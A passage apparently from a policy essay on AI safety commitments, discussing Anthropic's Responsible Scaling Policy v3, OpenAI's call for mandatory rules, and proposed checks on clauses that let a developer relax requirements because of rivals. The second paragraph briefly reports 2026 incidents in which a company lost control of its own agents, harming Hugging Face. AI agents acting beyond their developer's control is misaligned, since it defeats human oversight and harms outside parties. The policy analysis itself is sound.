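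In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz calls the policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments", because Anthropic can change it at any time and readers have to trust the company's judgement. He also asks why Anthropic would not at least try to meet the standard it wants for everyone. Citing the forecaster Peter Wildeford, he adds that Anthropic's experiment in governing itself will largely have failed if the company falls short of that standard even while it is ahead.

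The argument about competitors has some force for dangerous knowledge, because withholding a model prevents little if anyone can already use an equally capable one to plan a cyber attack. The argument is much weaker for the failures of 2026, in which a company lost control of its own agents. The harm to Hugging Face did not depend on what any rival had released, and better isolation at OpenAI could have prevented it.

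OpenAI now wants rules that also bind its competitors. In September, its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, wrote that the prospect of AI speeding up its own development "demands more than voluntary commitments", as The Business Times reports in *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*. A common legal minimum would make it harder for a developer to excuse relaxing its requirements by pointing to a rival's lower standards. Until one exists, a developer that wants to keep a clause allowing this could at least let others check whether its conditions are met. Before relaxing a requirement, the developer would have to name the rival's model, publish evidence that the model has the same dangerous capability, and have an outside assessor confirm that relaxing the requirement adds no further risk. The relaxation would end on a fixed date, or sooner if the rival withdrew its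 model.
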